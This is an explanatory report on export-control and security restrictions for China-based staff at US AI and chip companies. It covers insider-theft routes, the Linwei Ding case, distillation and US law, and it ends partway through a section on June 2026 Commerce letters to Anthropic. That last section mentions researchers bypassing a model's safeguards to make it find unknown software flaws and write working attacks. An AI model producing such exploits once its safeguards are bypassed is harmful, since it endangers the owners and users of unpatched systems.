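# Security and intellectual-property restrictions on China-based staff at AI companies

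## Who works in China for AI companies, and what can be restricted

Several American companies that build artificial-intelligence models, or the chips and cloud services behind them, employ engineers and researchers in mainland China. Some of these teams are about twenty years old or more, and they do work central to the companies' products, including testing processors, writing the software that runs on them, maintaining cloud services and doing basic research. Since the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips in 2022, employers have increasingly limited what these employees may see, moved their jobs to other countries or cut those jobs altogether.

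The term "China-based staff" covers everyone who works in mainland China, regardless of nationality or where their employer is headquartered. It includes an American programmer in Suzhou but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, though some of the same rules apply to that person on other grounds.

### The companies and their teams

Microsoft's staff in China do the widest range of work. Microsoft's *Greater China Region*, a careers page, lists mainland offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Suzhou and Wuxi, with jobs ranging from research and product development to cloud services and technical support. Engineers in Beijing and Shanghai work on Azure, its cloud computing service. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, also mentions a developer division, a unit called the Software Technology Centre Asia, and Microsoft AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou. Some of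 this work is close to the company's main AI products. Microsoft AI's *Senior Applied Scientist*, a job advertisement for Suzhou, describes a search group of more than 400 scientists and engineers who work on language and multimodal techniques, though they may not all be in China.

It is hard to say how many people Microsoft employs in China today. Xataka On's *Microsoft Wants Its Engineers in China to Leave the Country* put the total at about 9,000 in 2024, and Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese state-run Global Times, gave more than 9,000 full-time workers for 2022. The number is probably lower now, since Feng counted at least three rounds of cuts in the two years to June 2026, and corporate filings cited in Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China* show that at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures closed in five years. Payroll figures also leave out people at affiliated firms such as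 Wicresoft, a Microsoft venture with more than 10,000 staff. *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says* (Baptista, 2025) relayed news that Wicresoft was closing its Chinese business.

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which companies train and run large AI models. It has more than 4,000 employees in China, about 10% of its 42,000 worldwide, according to *英伟达中国的4000多名员工，何去何从？* (管, 申 and 董, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Its largest mainland office, in Shanghai, mostly does research and development. Nvidia sent a manager there from Silicon Valley in 2005 to run chip engineering, and from 2007 the team worked on several generations of GPUs. On data-centre GPUs, its engineers mainly handle physical implementation (turning a finished circuit description into a layout on silicon), verification, and tests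 of the manufactured chips, but they do not see the source code that describes the circuits.

The software teams in Shanghai have worked on more central parts of Nvidia's products. 管 and colleagues found a manager there whose LinkedIn profile describes leading work on TensorRT-LLM, a library that makes language models run faster on Nvidia hardware. They also found openings for engineers to improve NCCL, the library that moves data between GPUs. Both libraries are parts of products that Nvidia sells everywhere. The Beijing office deals more with customers and partners. In Shenzhen, engineers assemble and debug systems alongside the suppliers that build servers and racks.

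AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors, has more than 3,000 research and development staff in China, about 2,400 of them in Shanghai. They work on silicon design, system integration and software. The figure comes from a November 2026 interview with the head of AMD's Chinese research centre in City News Service's *AMD Showcases Next-Gen Chips, Deep Ecosystem Roots in China at CIIE*. Tom's Hardware's *Lisa Su meets China's vice premier during China visit* gave a higher figure of more than 4,000 engineers in May 2026, but that total includes Taipei, which probably explains much of the gap.

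The evidence is thinner for the other large companies. Amazon reported more than 10,000 employees in China in 2022, according to Verdict, but that figure covers all jobs and is four years old. Its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services, had more than 1,000 staff there at its peak, a figure repeated in Reuters' *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI research lab* in July 2025. Google (2026) advertised in April for engineers to build generative-AI systems for cloud customers from Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen, so it has technical roles on the mainland, though their number is unclear. Tesla opened an AI training centre in Shanghai's Lingang district in February 2026, and in August a company representative told the Global Times that Tesla was hiring faster for its assisted-driving team (*Reports of Tesla shutting down Shanghai data center ‘false’*).

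Reuters reported that OpenAI does not serve China and that Chinese businesses reach its models through Azure instead. This information concerns customers and does not show whether OpenAI, or its competitor Anthropic, has anyone working in the country.

| Company | People in China | Date | Technical work there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 9,000, before later cuts | 2024 | Research, cloud, developer tools, search and language models | Xataka On |
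| Nvidia | More than 4,000 | November 2026 | Chip implementation and testing, AI software, customer systems | 管 and colleagues |
| AMD | More than 3,000, research and development only | November 2026 | Chip design, system integration, software | City News Service |
| Amazon | More than 10,000, all jobs | 2022 | Cloud services | Verdict |
| Google | No figure | April 2026 | Generative AI for cloud customers | Google |
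| Tesla | No figure | August 2026 | Assisted driving, AI training | Global Times |

### Why companies hire in China

The oldest of these AI research operations was set up to draw on Chinese talent. In November 1998 Microsoft (1998) announced its first Asian research laboratory, Microsoft Research China, in Beijing. The company planned to spend about $80 million over six years and to expand the laboratory from five employees to 100. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist known for speech recognition, would lead it. The laboratory would study speech, vision, graphics and natural language, partly to adapt software to the Chinese market and partly as basic research.

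Microsoft also promised to work closely with the Chinese government and local universities and to support the growth of a strong Chinese computing industry. China's information-industry minister welcomed the plan because it would speed up the country's development and train scientists. Transferring skills from Microsoft to China was therefore a selling point in 1998. By 2024, Xataka On reported, American companies with large Chinese engineering teams were under pressure to limit such transfers.

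The laboratory is now called Microsoft Research Asia. Its alumni include senior leaders at the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and DeepSeek. Its *About us* page lists locations in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. Reuters reports that the last three opened after the United States began to restrict AI exports.

Access to engineers is still a reason to stay in China, even where sales are small. Microsoft said in 2024 that China brought in 1.5% of its global revenue, and some executives had argued in 2023 that the political risk was not worth the return. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft stayed partly because it believed it needed a presence there to keep access to Chinese engineering talent. The other reason was customers such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the clothing retailer Shein, which serve buyers in the West and use Azure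 to manage data in line with foreign rules. By the mid-2020s, helping Chinese companies expand abroad had become Microsoft's largest China-linked business.

The Chinese market itself matters much more for the chip companies and Tesla. trend's *AMD baut wegen KI-Nachfrage Produktion in Taiwan aus* quotes AMD's chief executive as saying that China supplies about 20% of the company's revenue. China supplied roughly 22% of Tesla's revenue in 2025. Customers on that scale want engineers nearby, and suppliers also learn from them. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model, it had to set aside 20 of the 132 computing units on each Nvidia H800 chip to handle traffic between chips. In its technical report, DeepSeek asked hardware makers for a dedicated processor to do that job, and Nvidia later changed its communication software so that the traffic takes up fewer units. 管 and colleagues, who describe the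 episode, also found that Nvidia has a product manager in China whose job is to obtain new models from Chinese developers before release and find out what they need from its chips. That job seems very hard to do well from California.

Data is another reason, at least for Tesla. The company keeps the data it generates in China inside the country. It can train driving software there at the Lingang centre, but it needs staff on site to do so.

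### Location, nationality and ownership

Three different facts about a person can trigger a restriction, and it is more common than one might expect for only one or two of them to apply. Journalists often write about "Chinese engineers" as if they were a single legal category.

The restrictions depend partly on where the person works. Reuters reported that US export controls on chips and AI models have restricted what Microsoft's China-based engineers can access. Sending controlled technology to someone in Beijing is generally an export to China, even if that person is American. Location also explains why some Nvidia engineers from China have travelled to India to test chip samples that the company can no longer easily ship to them.

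Restrictions based on nationality can apply wherever a person works. Under US export law, a "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its California office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). An employer may therefore need a licence before a Chinese citizen on a work visa can read a controlled chip design, but a Chinese citizen with a green card can read it without one.

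Some restrictions depend on a company's ownership. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department published new licensing requirements for overseas data centres that provide large-scale remote computing to Chinese companies. These requirements depend on the customer being a Chinese company, so they can apply even if the machines are in Malaysia, regardless of the nationality of the engineer who logs in. Some of Nvidia's staff in China run computing clusters for such customers, and they told 管 and colleagues that they worry about having less work.

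A company's ownership can affect its China-based employees' access even when the owner is not Chinese. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *Tesla Weighs Sale of China Business*, that Tesla executives had been preparing to separate the Chinese business ahead of a possible merger with SpaceX, a major US defence contractor. One option was to create separate office systems and bar China-based employees from direct access to the rest of the company. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, called the report "absurdly fake news", and Tesla China also denied it (Ma and Tao, 2026, *Tesla denies report of considering selling China business*). Under such a plan, engineers could lose access because their employer had a new parent company, even though their workplace and nationality had not changed.

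The distinction between location and nationality matters when staff relocate. If a Chinese citizen who works on Azure in Beijing transfers to Vancouver, a rule about sending technology to China no longer applies on the basis of location, but any rule based on Chinese citizenship still applies. Some rules combine the tests. The US Justice Department's data-security rule restricts dealings with "covered persons", which include companies with certain ties to China and foreign individuals who mainly live there.

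### What companies protect

The things at stake differ in how easily someone can copy them and in how much harm a copy does.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it.
- Training code is the software that produces a model, and it matters because a competitor can use it to skip years of trial and error and to build the next model as well.
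- Chip designs would give a rival a head start on hardware that export controls are supposed to keep scarce. Nvidia's spokesperson said in 2025 that the company sends no GPU designs to China for modification to meet those controls, according to Евроком's *Nvidia планира изследователски център в Китай* (2025).
- User data can expose customers to surveillance, fraud or blackmail. The Justice Department's rule restricts some American organisations from sending datasets to employees, vendors and investors in China, as summarised in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China*.
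- Unpatched software flaws are security holes that the maker has yet to fix, and until the fix reaches customers, anyone who knows of one may be able to break into their systems.
- Unwritten know-how is what engineers have learned by doing the work, such as which approaches fail and why, and it lets a new employer repeat a result without a single stolen file.

A company can encrypt files and log who opens them, but employees take their know-how with them when they change jobs, often legally. Staff turnover is therefore a rough guide to how fast know-how spreads. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2025 that about 0.9% of the company's staff in China left each year. Microsoft's rate there was roughly 17% in the mid-2010s, and its former China head told Reuters that the company later brought it below 10%.

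Employers restrict access in several ways, often in combination. They can withhold source code or designs and give the team in China narrower tasks. They can sort staff into access tiers, which set the code, data, models or machines each employee can use. An engineer in China may also work remotely on equipment that stays abroad, or through a "digital escort", a security-cleared worker in the United States who enters the engineer's commands on a sensitive system. More drastically, companies offer staff transfers to other countries, cut their jobs or close whole laboratories. Some vet employees who have moved from China or keep ties there. The Chinese government also imposes restrictions, including controls on the export of data and technology and exit restrictions, which stop people from leaving the country or require them to get approval first.

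## How secrets could leave through staff in China, and the evidence that they do

An "insider threat" is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information, or sabotages systems, whether willingly or under pressure. Secrets could leave through staff in China in roughly four ways. An employee could steal files, a rival could hire the employee for what they know, the Chinese state could order the employee to help, or an intruder could take over the employee's laptop or login. There is much better public evidence of theft than of state compulsion, and most of the evidence concerns people who worked in the United States.

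### Theft and recruitment

Insiders who steal secrets usually start with access their employer gave them for ordinary work. An engineer who can read a chip specification can also retype it or photograph the screen, and monitoring software detects only some of this copying.

Recruitment is harder to classify because hiring a rival's engineer for general skill and experience is normally legal. It becomes a trade-secret case when the engineer brings protected material along, whether or not the hiring company is Chinese. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These are xAI's claims in a civil suit, not a court's findings.

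The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google engineer describes Chinese state-sponsored "talent programs" that encourage people doing research abroad to bring their skills to China by offering salaries, research funds and laboratory space. An engineer who already lives in Shanghai can join a Chinese rival without such a programme, a visa or a move. But Nvidia's very low staff turnover in China suggests that few of its engineers were doing so.

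Some recruits may not know who they are working for. In November 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat relayed a New York Times report that China's state security ministry had spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips and collecting intelligence on the industry. Alex Joske, who runs a consultancy on Chinese security affairs, said the ministry often uses companies as fronts and is good at using people as agents without telling them.

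### Compulsion by the state

An intelligence officer might ask for help even from an employee who would never steal. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". They must also keep secret what they learn about that work, so an engineer who received a request probably could not lawfully warn their employer.

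People disagree about how far this binds employees of foreign companies. On the broad reading, it covers nearly all of a company's staff in China, because the Chinese subsidiary is an organisation under Chinese law and most of its staff are Chinese citizens. Neither the subsidiary nor its staff could count on a court to side with them against a security agency.

On the narrow reading, the words "in accordance with law" limit the duty to requests that are otherwise lawful. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work, including up to 15 days' detention, but does not mention people who merely decline to help. The law also does not specifically require anyone to hand over an employer's trade secrets.

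China's government defends something close to the narrow reading. Foreign Ministry spokespeople have pointed to Article 8 and said that the government does not ask companies or individuals to break local law by supplying data held abroad. That assurance does not cover source code that an engineer can open on a machine in Beijing.

What an officer can do in practice probably matters more to the employee than the dispute over wording. Someone in Beijing may face questioning at home or an order not to leave the country, whatever Article 7 means. The authorities have much less hold over an engineer in Vancouver, though they can still reach relatives in China. The legal duty depends less on location. Article 7 sets no geographical limit, so its wording also covers a Chinese citizen in Seattle. An American programmer in Suzhou is not a Chinese citizen, so the duty reaches that person mainly through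 the subsidiary.

China's rules on software flaws are more concrete. Three government bodies issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company that provides network products in China must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry "within 2 days" of learning of it (English-language accounts usually say 48 hours). The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and likely harm. Repairs often take longer than two days, so the ministry can learn of a flaw while customers around the world are still exposed. China presents the rules as a way to get flaws fixed and protect networks, but critics fear that the reports help state hackers exploit flaws before they are fixed.

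This duty falls on the company; the rules only encourage individuals who find flaws to report them to the government. They forbid people to pass unpublished flaws to organisations or individuals overseas, but make an exception for the maker of the product, so an engineer in Suzhou may tell Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft's software. The difficulty for a foreign employer is that the reporting period may start as soon as the engineer finds the flaw, because the Chinese subsidiary arguably knows of it from then. If a company keeps such work outside China, its Chinese subsidiary at least will not be the first to know of a flaw.

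### Compromised devices and accounts

An intruder who controls an engineer's login can reach whatever that engineer can reach, without the engineer's cooperation. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that hackers aligned with China tried to steal the logins of AI policy experts by posing as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official. The security company Proofpoint had identified the campaign. The same trick could work on an engineer.

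It is unclear how much location adds to this risk. The Chinese authorities can physically reach a laptop in Shanghai. But attackers can send a fake email to California just as easily as to Shanghai, and a California account may well give access to more valuable systems.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is the former Google engineer in the indictment. Google hired him in 2019, and he wrote software that helped graphics processors run efficiently in the company's AI data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential material about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it.

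According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files in May 2022 and continued periodically for about a year. Google had a system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. To get around it, Ding copied text from confidential files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. The FBI later found more than 1,000 files there, covering Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems for graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges list seven categories of trade secrets, none of which is model weights.

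Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The pay was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and took part in meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large AI clusters. He did not tell Google about either company.

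Ding's sales pitch mixed stolen documents with experience he could have described legally. On one slide, which The Wire China quoted in its report on the trial, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms on this scale. According to a Zhisuan document for colleagues, they only had to replicate and upgrade Google's platform, then develop a version suited to China.

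Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, during another of his trips to China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. While he was away, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on three days so that he would seem to be in the office. Google found a year of earlier uploads only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

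On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages and quotes an FBI official who called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

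That second part of the verdict did not last. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government, or a body it controls, would benefit. In April 2025, before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reported that after the trial he called it a "real stretch" to find an intent to benefit a foreign government at the time of the uploads.

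In June 2026 Chhabria refused to order a new trial and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023, months after the main copying, Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government.

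Ding's theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

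In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

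The courts have established that an engineer who wanted to build a business in China committed a large theft, but not that he did it for the Chinese state. Later accounts of the case sometimes leave out this distinction. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), published in December, mentioned the espionage conviction but not the acquittal.

### Other cases

In another case involving Google's secrets, the Department of Justice announced charges against three engineers living in San Jose (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and of moving confidential data to places that included Iran. These were allegations in an indictment, and they concern Iran and people living in California rather than staff in China.

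A case about Tesla's battery technology involved two men who did live in China, Klaus Pflugbeil and his alleged partner, Yilong Shao, both residents of Ningbo. Pflugbeil offered stolen trade secrets to undercover agents for $15 million at a Las Vegas trade conference in 2023, according to Trud's *Сексуален шпионаж*. A court sentenced him to 24 months in prison, while Shao remained at large. Both had once worked for a Canadian manufacturer that Tesla bought in 2019, and prosecutors said they used its secrets to build a competing business in China. The case shows that people in China can exploit stolen technology, but these men were former employees of an acquired firm, and the technology was unrelated to AI.

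ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had misappropriated data about its technology. This case is closer to what employers worry about because it involved a member of the company's staff in China, although ASML supplies chipmakers and does not build AI models or processors itself.

Cases that depend on proving a state's role have a poor recent record. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped charges mid-trial against companies in the Pangang Group, which it had accused of stealing DuPont's process for making a white pigment. The department cannot bring the charges again. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* noted that this was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act.

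### Reports of growing espionage in 2026

The New York Times published an investigation on 2 December 2026 into spying on American AI companies, based on court records and more than 20 interviews with company employees, security experts and former law enforcement officials. According to IANS, the reporters found that foreign spies were approaching the companies more often and more aggressively, and that the threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. The subject was already prominent because of allegations, which China denies, that a woman involved with Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset.

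One engineer in Google's AI division said a woman had approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his own and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses romance or friendship to extract secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have issued new advice to staff, such as not to drink alone in hotel bars.

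The Times also reported, citing six people, that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Justice and Commerce Departments had set it up in early 2023 to fight technology theft and export violations, and it had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* reports that the White House did not answer questions about the closure but said counterintelligence arrests rose 42% in 2025. In November the Justice Department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force, partly to guard against foreign states misusing advanced AI.

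Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited former intelligence staff to counter spying by governments (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Approaches have probably increased, but the figures are weak evidence of it. The honey-trap estimate comes from one person and counts suspicions, which tend to rise once a company warns its staff about honey traps. The government figures cited in the coverage are more reliable, but they cover cleared defence contractors and universities, not AI firms alone. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information from this group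 in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 a year earlier. However, the group's suspicious-contact reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so the trend depends on which measure is used.

### What the cases show about location

The OpenAI case in the Times investigation also took place in the United States. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. In the cases above, no AI company accused, and no prosecutor charged, an employee whose job was in China.

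Ding's case is weak support for restrictions on China-based staff. He worked in California, so a rule about what staff in China may see would not have applied to his normal work. He had become a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google would therefore not have needed a deemed-export licence to show him controlled technology when the copying began. Tighter limits on which files he could copy might have stopped him, but they would have to cover everyone in a similar job.

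The Ding case gives some reason to pay attention to location. Google automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China, and when Ding uploaded files from there, Google caught the upload within days, although it had missed a year of his earlier uploads at the time. This is only a hint that activity from China receives closer scrutiny, because the indictment gives no reason for the alert.

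The shortage of cases against China-based employees is weak evidence of how common such thefts are. Thefts could be rare, or employers may have already kept the most valuable material away from these teams, as Nvidia does with the source code for its chip circuits. Thefts in China are also harder to detect and prosecute from the United States. The FBI could search Ding's home within days of his last day at Google, but it cannot do that in Shanghai, and Shao has stayed out of its reach. An employee who helped under Article 7 would have a legal duty to keep quiet about it, and a company that discovered a leak might prefer to dismiss someone without publicity. Trud mentions a House committee's count of more than 60 Chinese espionage cases over four years, but those cases involve espionage inside the United States.

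Public cases can overstate China's share of all trade-secret theft while missing much of what happens inside China. Investigators look hardest where they already expect to find something, and Chhabria's remark about the choice to prosecute Ding suggests that a link to China can make charges more likely. Public cases therefore do not support a reliable estimate of how often China-based staff steal from AI companies.

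### Copying a model without any staff

A developer may not need an insider to copy a competitor's model. In a method called distillation, it sends a very large number of prompts to the model through the public interface, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This gives its model some of the original's abilities without access to the weights. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused one company of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

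Restrictions on employees do not prevent this. A company has to look for it among its customers, for example by checking who opens accounts and watching for unusual volumes of prompts. But a model's answers do not normally reveal the layout of a chip, an unpatched flaw in a cloud service or the cluster software that Ding copied. The security case for restricting staff in China is therefore stronger for protecting those secrets than for protecting the abilities of a model that anyone with an account can query.

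## What US law forbids staff in China to receive

US restrictions on what staff in China may receive come from separate programmes, not a single list. The Commerce Department controls exports of technology, software and hardware, while the Justice Department runs a programme for personal data about Americans. The Pentagon also bans support from China for its cloud systems. Commerce and Justice use different tests to decide whom to restrict, and their rules only loosely match companies' concerns. The rules are strict about advanced chip designs, but no standing rule names AI model weights.

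### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information, such as a circuit layout, needed to develop, produce or use an item.

To find out whether it needs a licence to export something, a company first checks whether the EAR cover the item, then finds its classification number on a control list, and then checks whether items with that number need a licence for the particular destination, user and purpose. Advanced AI chips need a licence to go to China, but much ordinary commercial software does not.

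BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". This includes an email to Shanghai or a laptop carried abroad in a suitcase, even if the recipient is American.

The same section covers deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the wording reproduced by CustomsMobile. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. A similar rule, with some exemptions, applies to releases of controlled US technology or source code in third countries such as Canada.

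Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.15*), technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it or hears about it in conversation, even if no one sends a file. Sharing a screen on a video call can count as a release. Using a password to release technology to someone requires the same authorisation as exporting it to them.

Deemed exports cover less than ordinary exports do. They include source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign person in the United States also doesn't need an export licence just to operate a controlled machine, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*. A Chinese citizen in Seattle can therefore run programs on a controlled GPU server without a licence, but sending the same server to Shanghai would require one.

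Licences for individual employees are slow to get. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Approval may depend on a technology control plan, which sets out the company's procedures for who may access such material. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

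The maximum civil penalty for breaking these rules is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad. Individuals who break the rules wilfully can face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties probably encourage employers to restrict more than the law requires.

### Published work and fundamental research

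Two exclusions keep much AI research outside the EAR. Section 734.7 excludes information and software that are publicly available without limits on redistribution, such as conference papers, open-source libraries and, in general, AI models whose weights anyone can download. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely.

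The second carve-out covers companies as well as universities, so it matters to a laboratory such as Microsoft Research Asia. Researchers in Beijing can discuss unpublished results with colleagues in Redmond if they intend to publish them and are free to do so. They lose that protection if the company decides to keep the results secret. The carve-out also does not cover controlled material used in the research. If the Beijing team needs the confidential specification of a restricted chip for an experiment, sharing it with them still requires a licence, even if the team will publish everything it learns.

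### Chips and their designs

Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. The chips are classified under 3A090, and their design information under separate technology entries, chiefly 3E001. Sending a sample chip to Shanghai for testing can therefore require a licence, and so can sending its design files.

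Hardware policy has since loosened a little. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. In export law, "commodities" excludes technology, so the change does not seem to help an engineer who wants design files. It has not restored a normal chip trade either. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that by late November Nvidia had stopped shipping its H200 processors to China despite holding some US licences, and that Beijing had withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000.

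The 2022 chip rules are less strict for Chinese citizens in the United States than for staff in China. BIS imposed the rules mainly as "regional stability" controls, and its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) says that these controls do not apply to deemed exports. Under that guidance, a Chinese citizen in California would not need a licence on regional-stability grounds to read the design of an advanced AI chip, while an American in Shanghai would. Other controls on the same file could still require a licence for the Chinese citizen. BIS has amended the chip rules several times since 2022, so an employer would have to check the current text before relying on this guidance.

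Under the same guidance, a foreign person who lawfully received technology before the new controls began does not need a licence to retain that knowledge. Where the controls apply, however, the person needs a licence before receiving different technology, even if it has the same classification number.

American citizens and permanent residents who work in China also need a licence to deliver or service certain items for advanced chip factories there, even if the items themselves fall outside the EAR. BIS excluded clerical work, such as arranging a shipment, from this requirement. Most AI engineers will never work with chip factories, so the rule won't affect them.

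### The abandoned rule on model weights

For a short time, the US government planned to control model weights much as it controls chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created a new classification number, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), sending such weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed denial for all countries except a list of close partners, which did not include China. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

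Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Without that entry, it is unsettled whether weights count as "technology" for some other controlled item. Just Security notes a related difficulty, which is that a model may generate controlled information on request. An employee who tests an unreleased model's ability to help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks may receive such information even if nobody at the company has written it down. Some outputs could also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's stricter rules for military technology. The department's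 policy under those rules is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

BIS can restrict a particular item without issuing a general rule. It does this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it must obtain a licence for exports that might not otherwise need one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter for two AI models.

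Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June. They had similar technical foundations, but Fable 5 went to the public with additional safety restrictions, and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the company received the order at 5.21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any other country or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

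Lawyers at Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq that Commerce reportedly acted after another US company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and make it find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. They said Commerce relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It also relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

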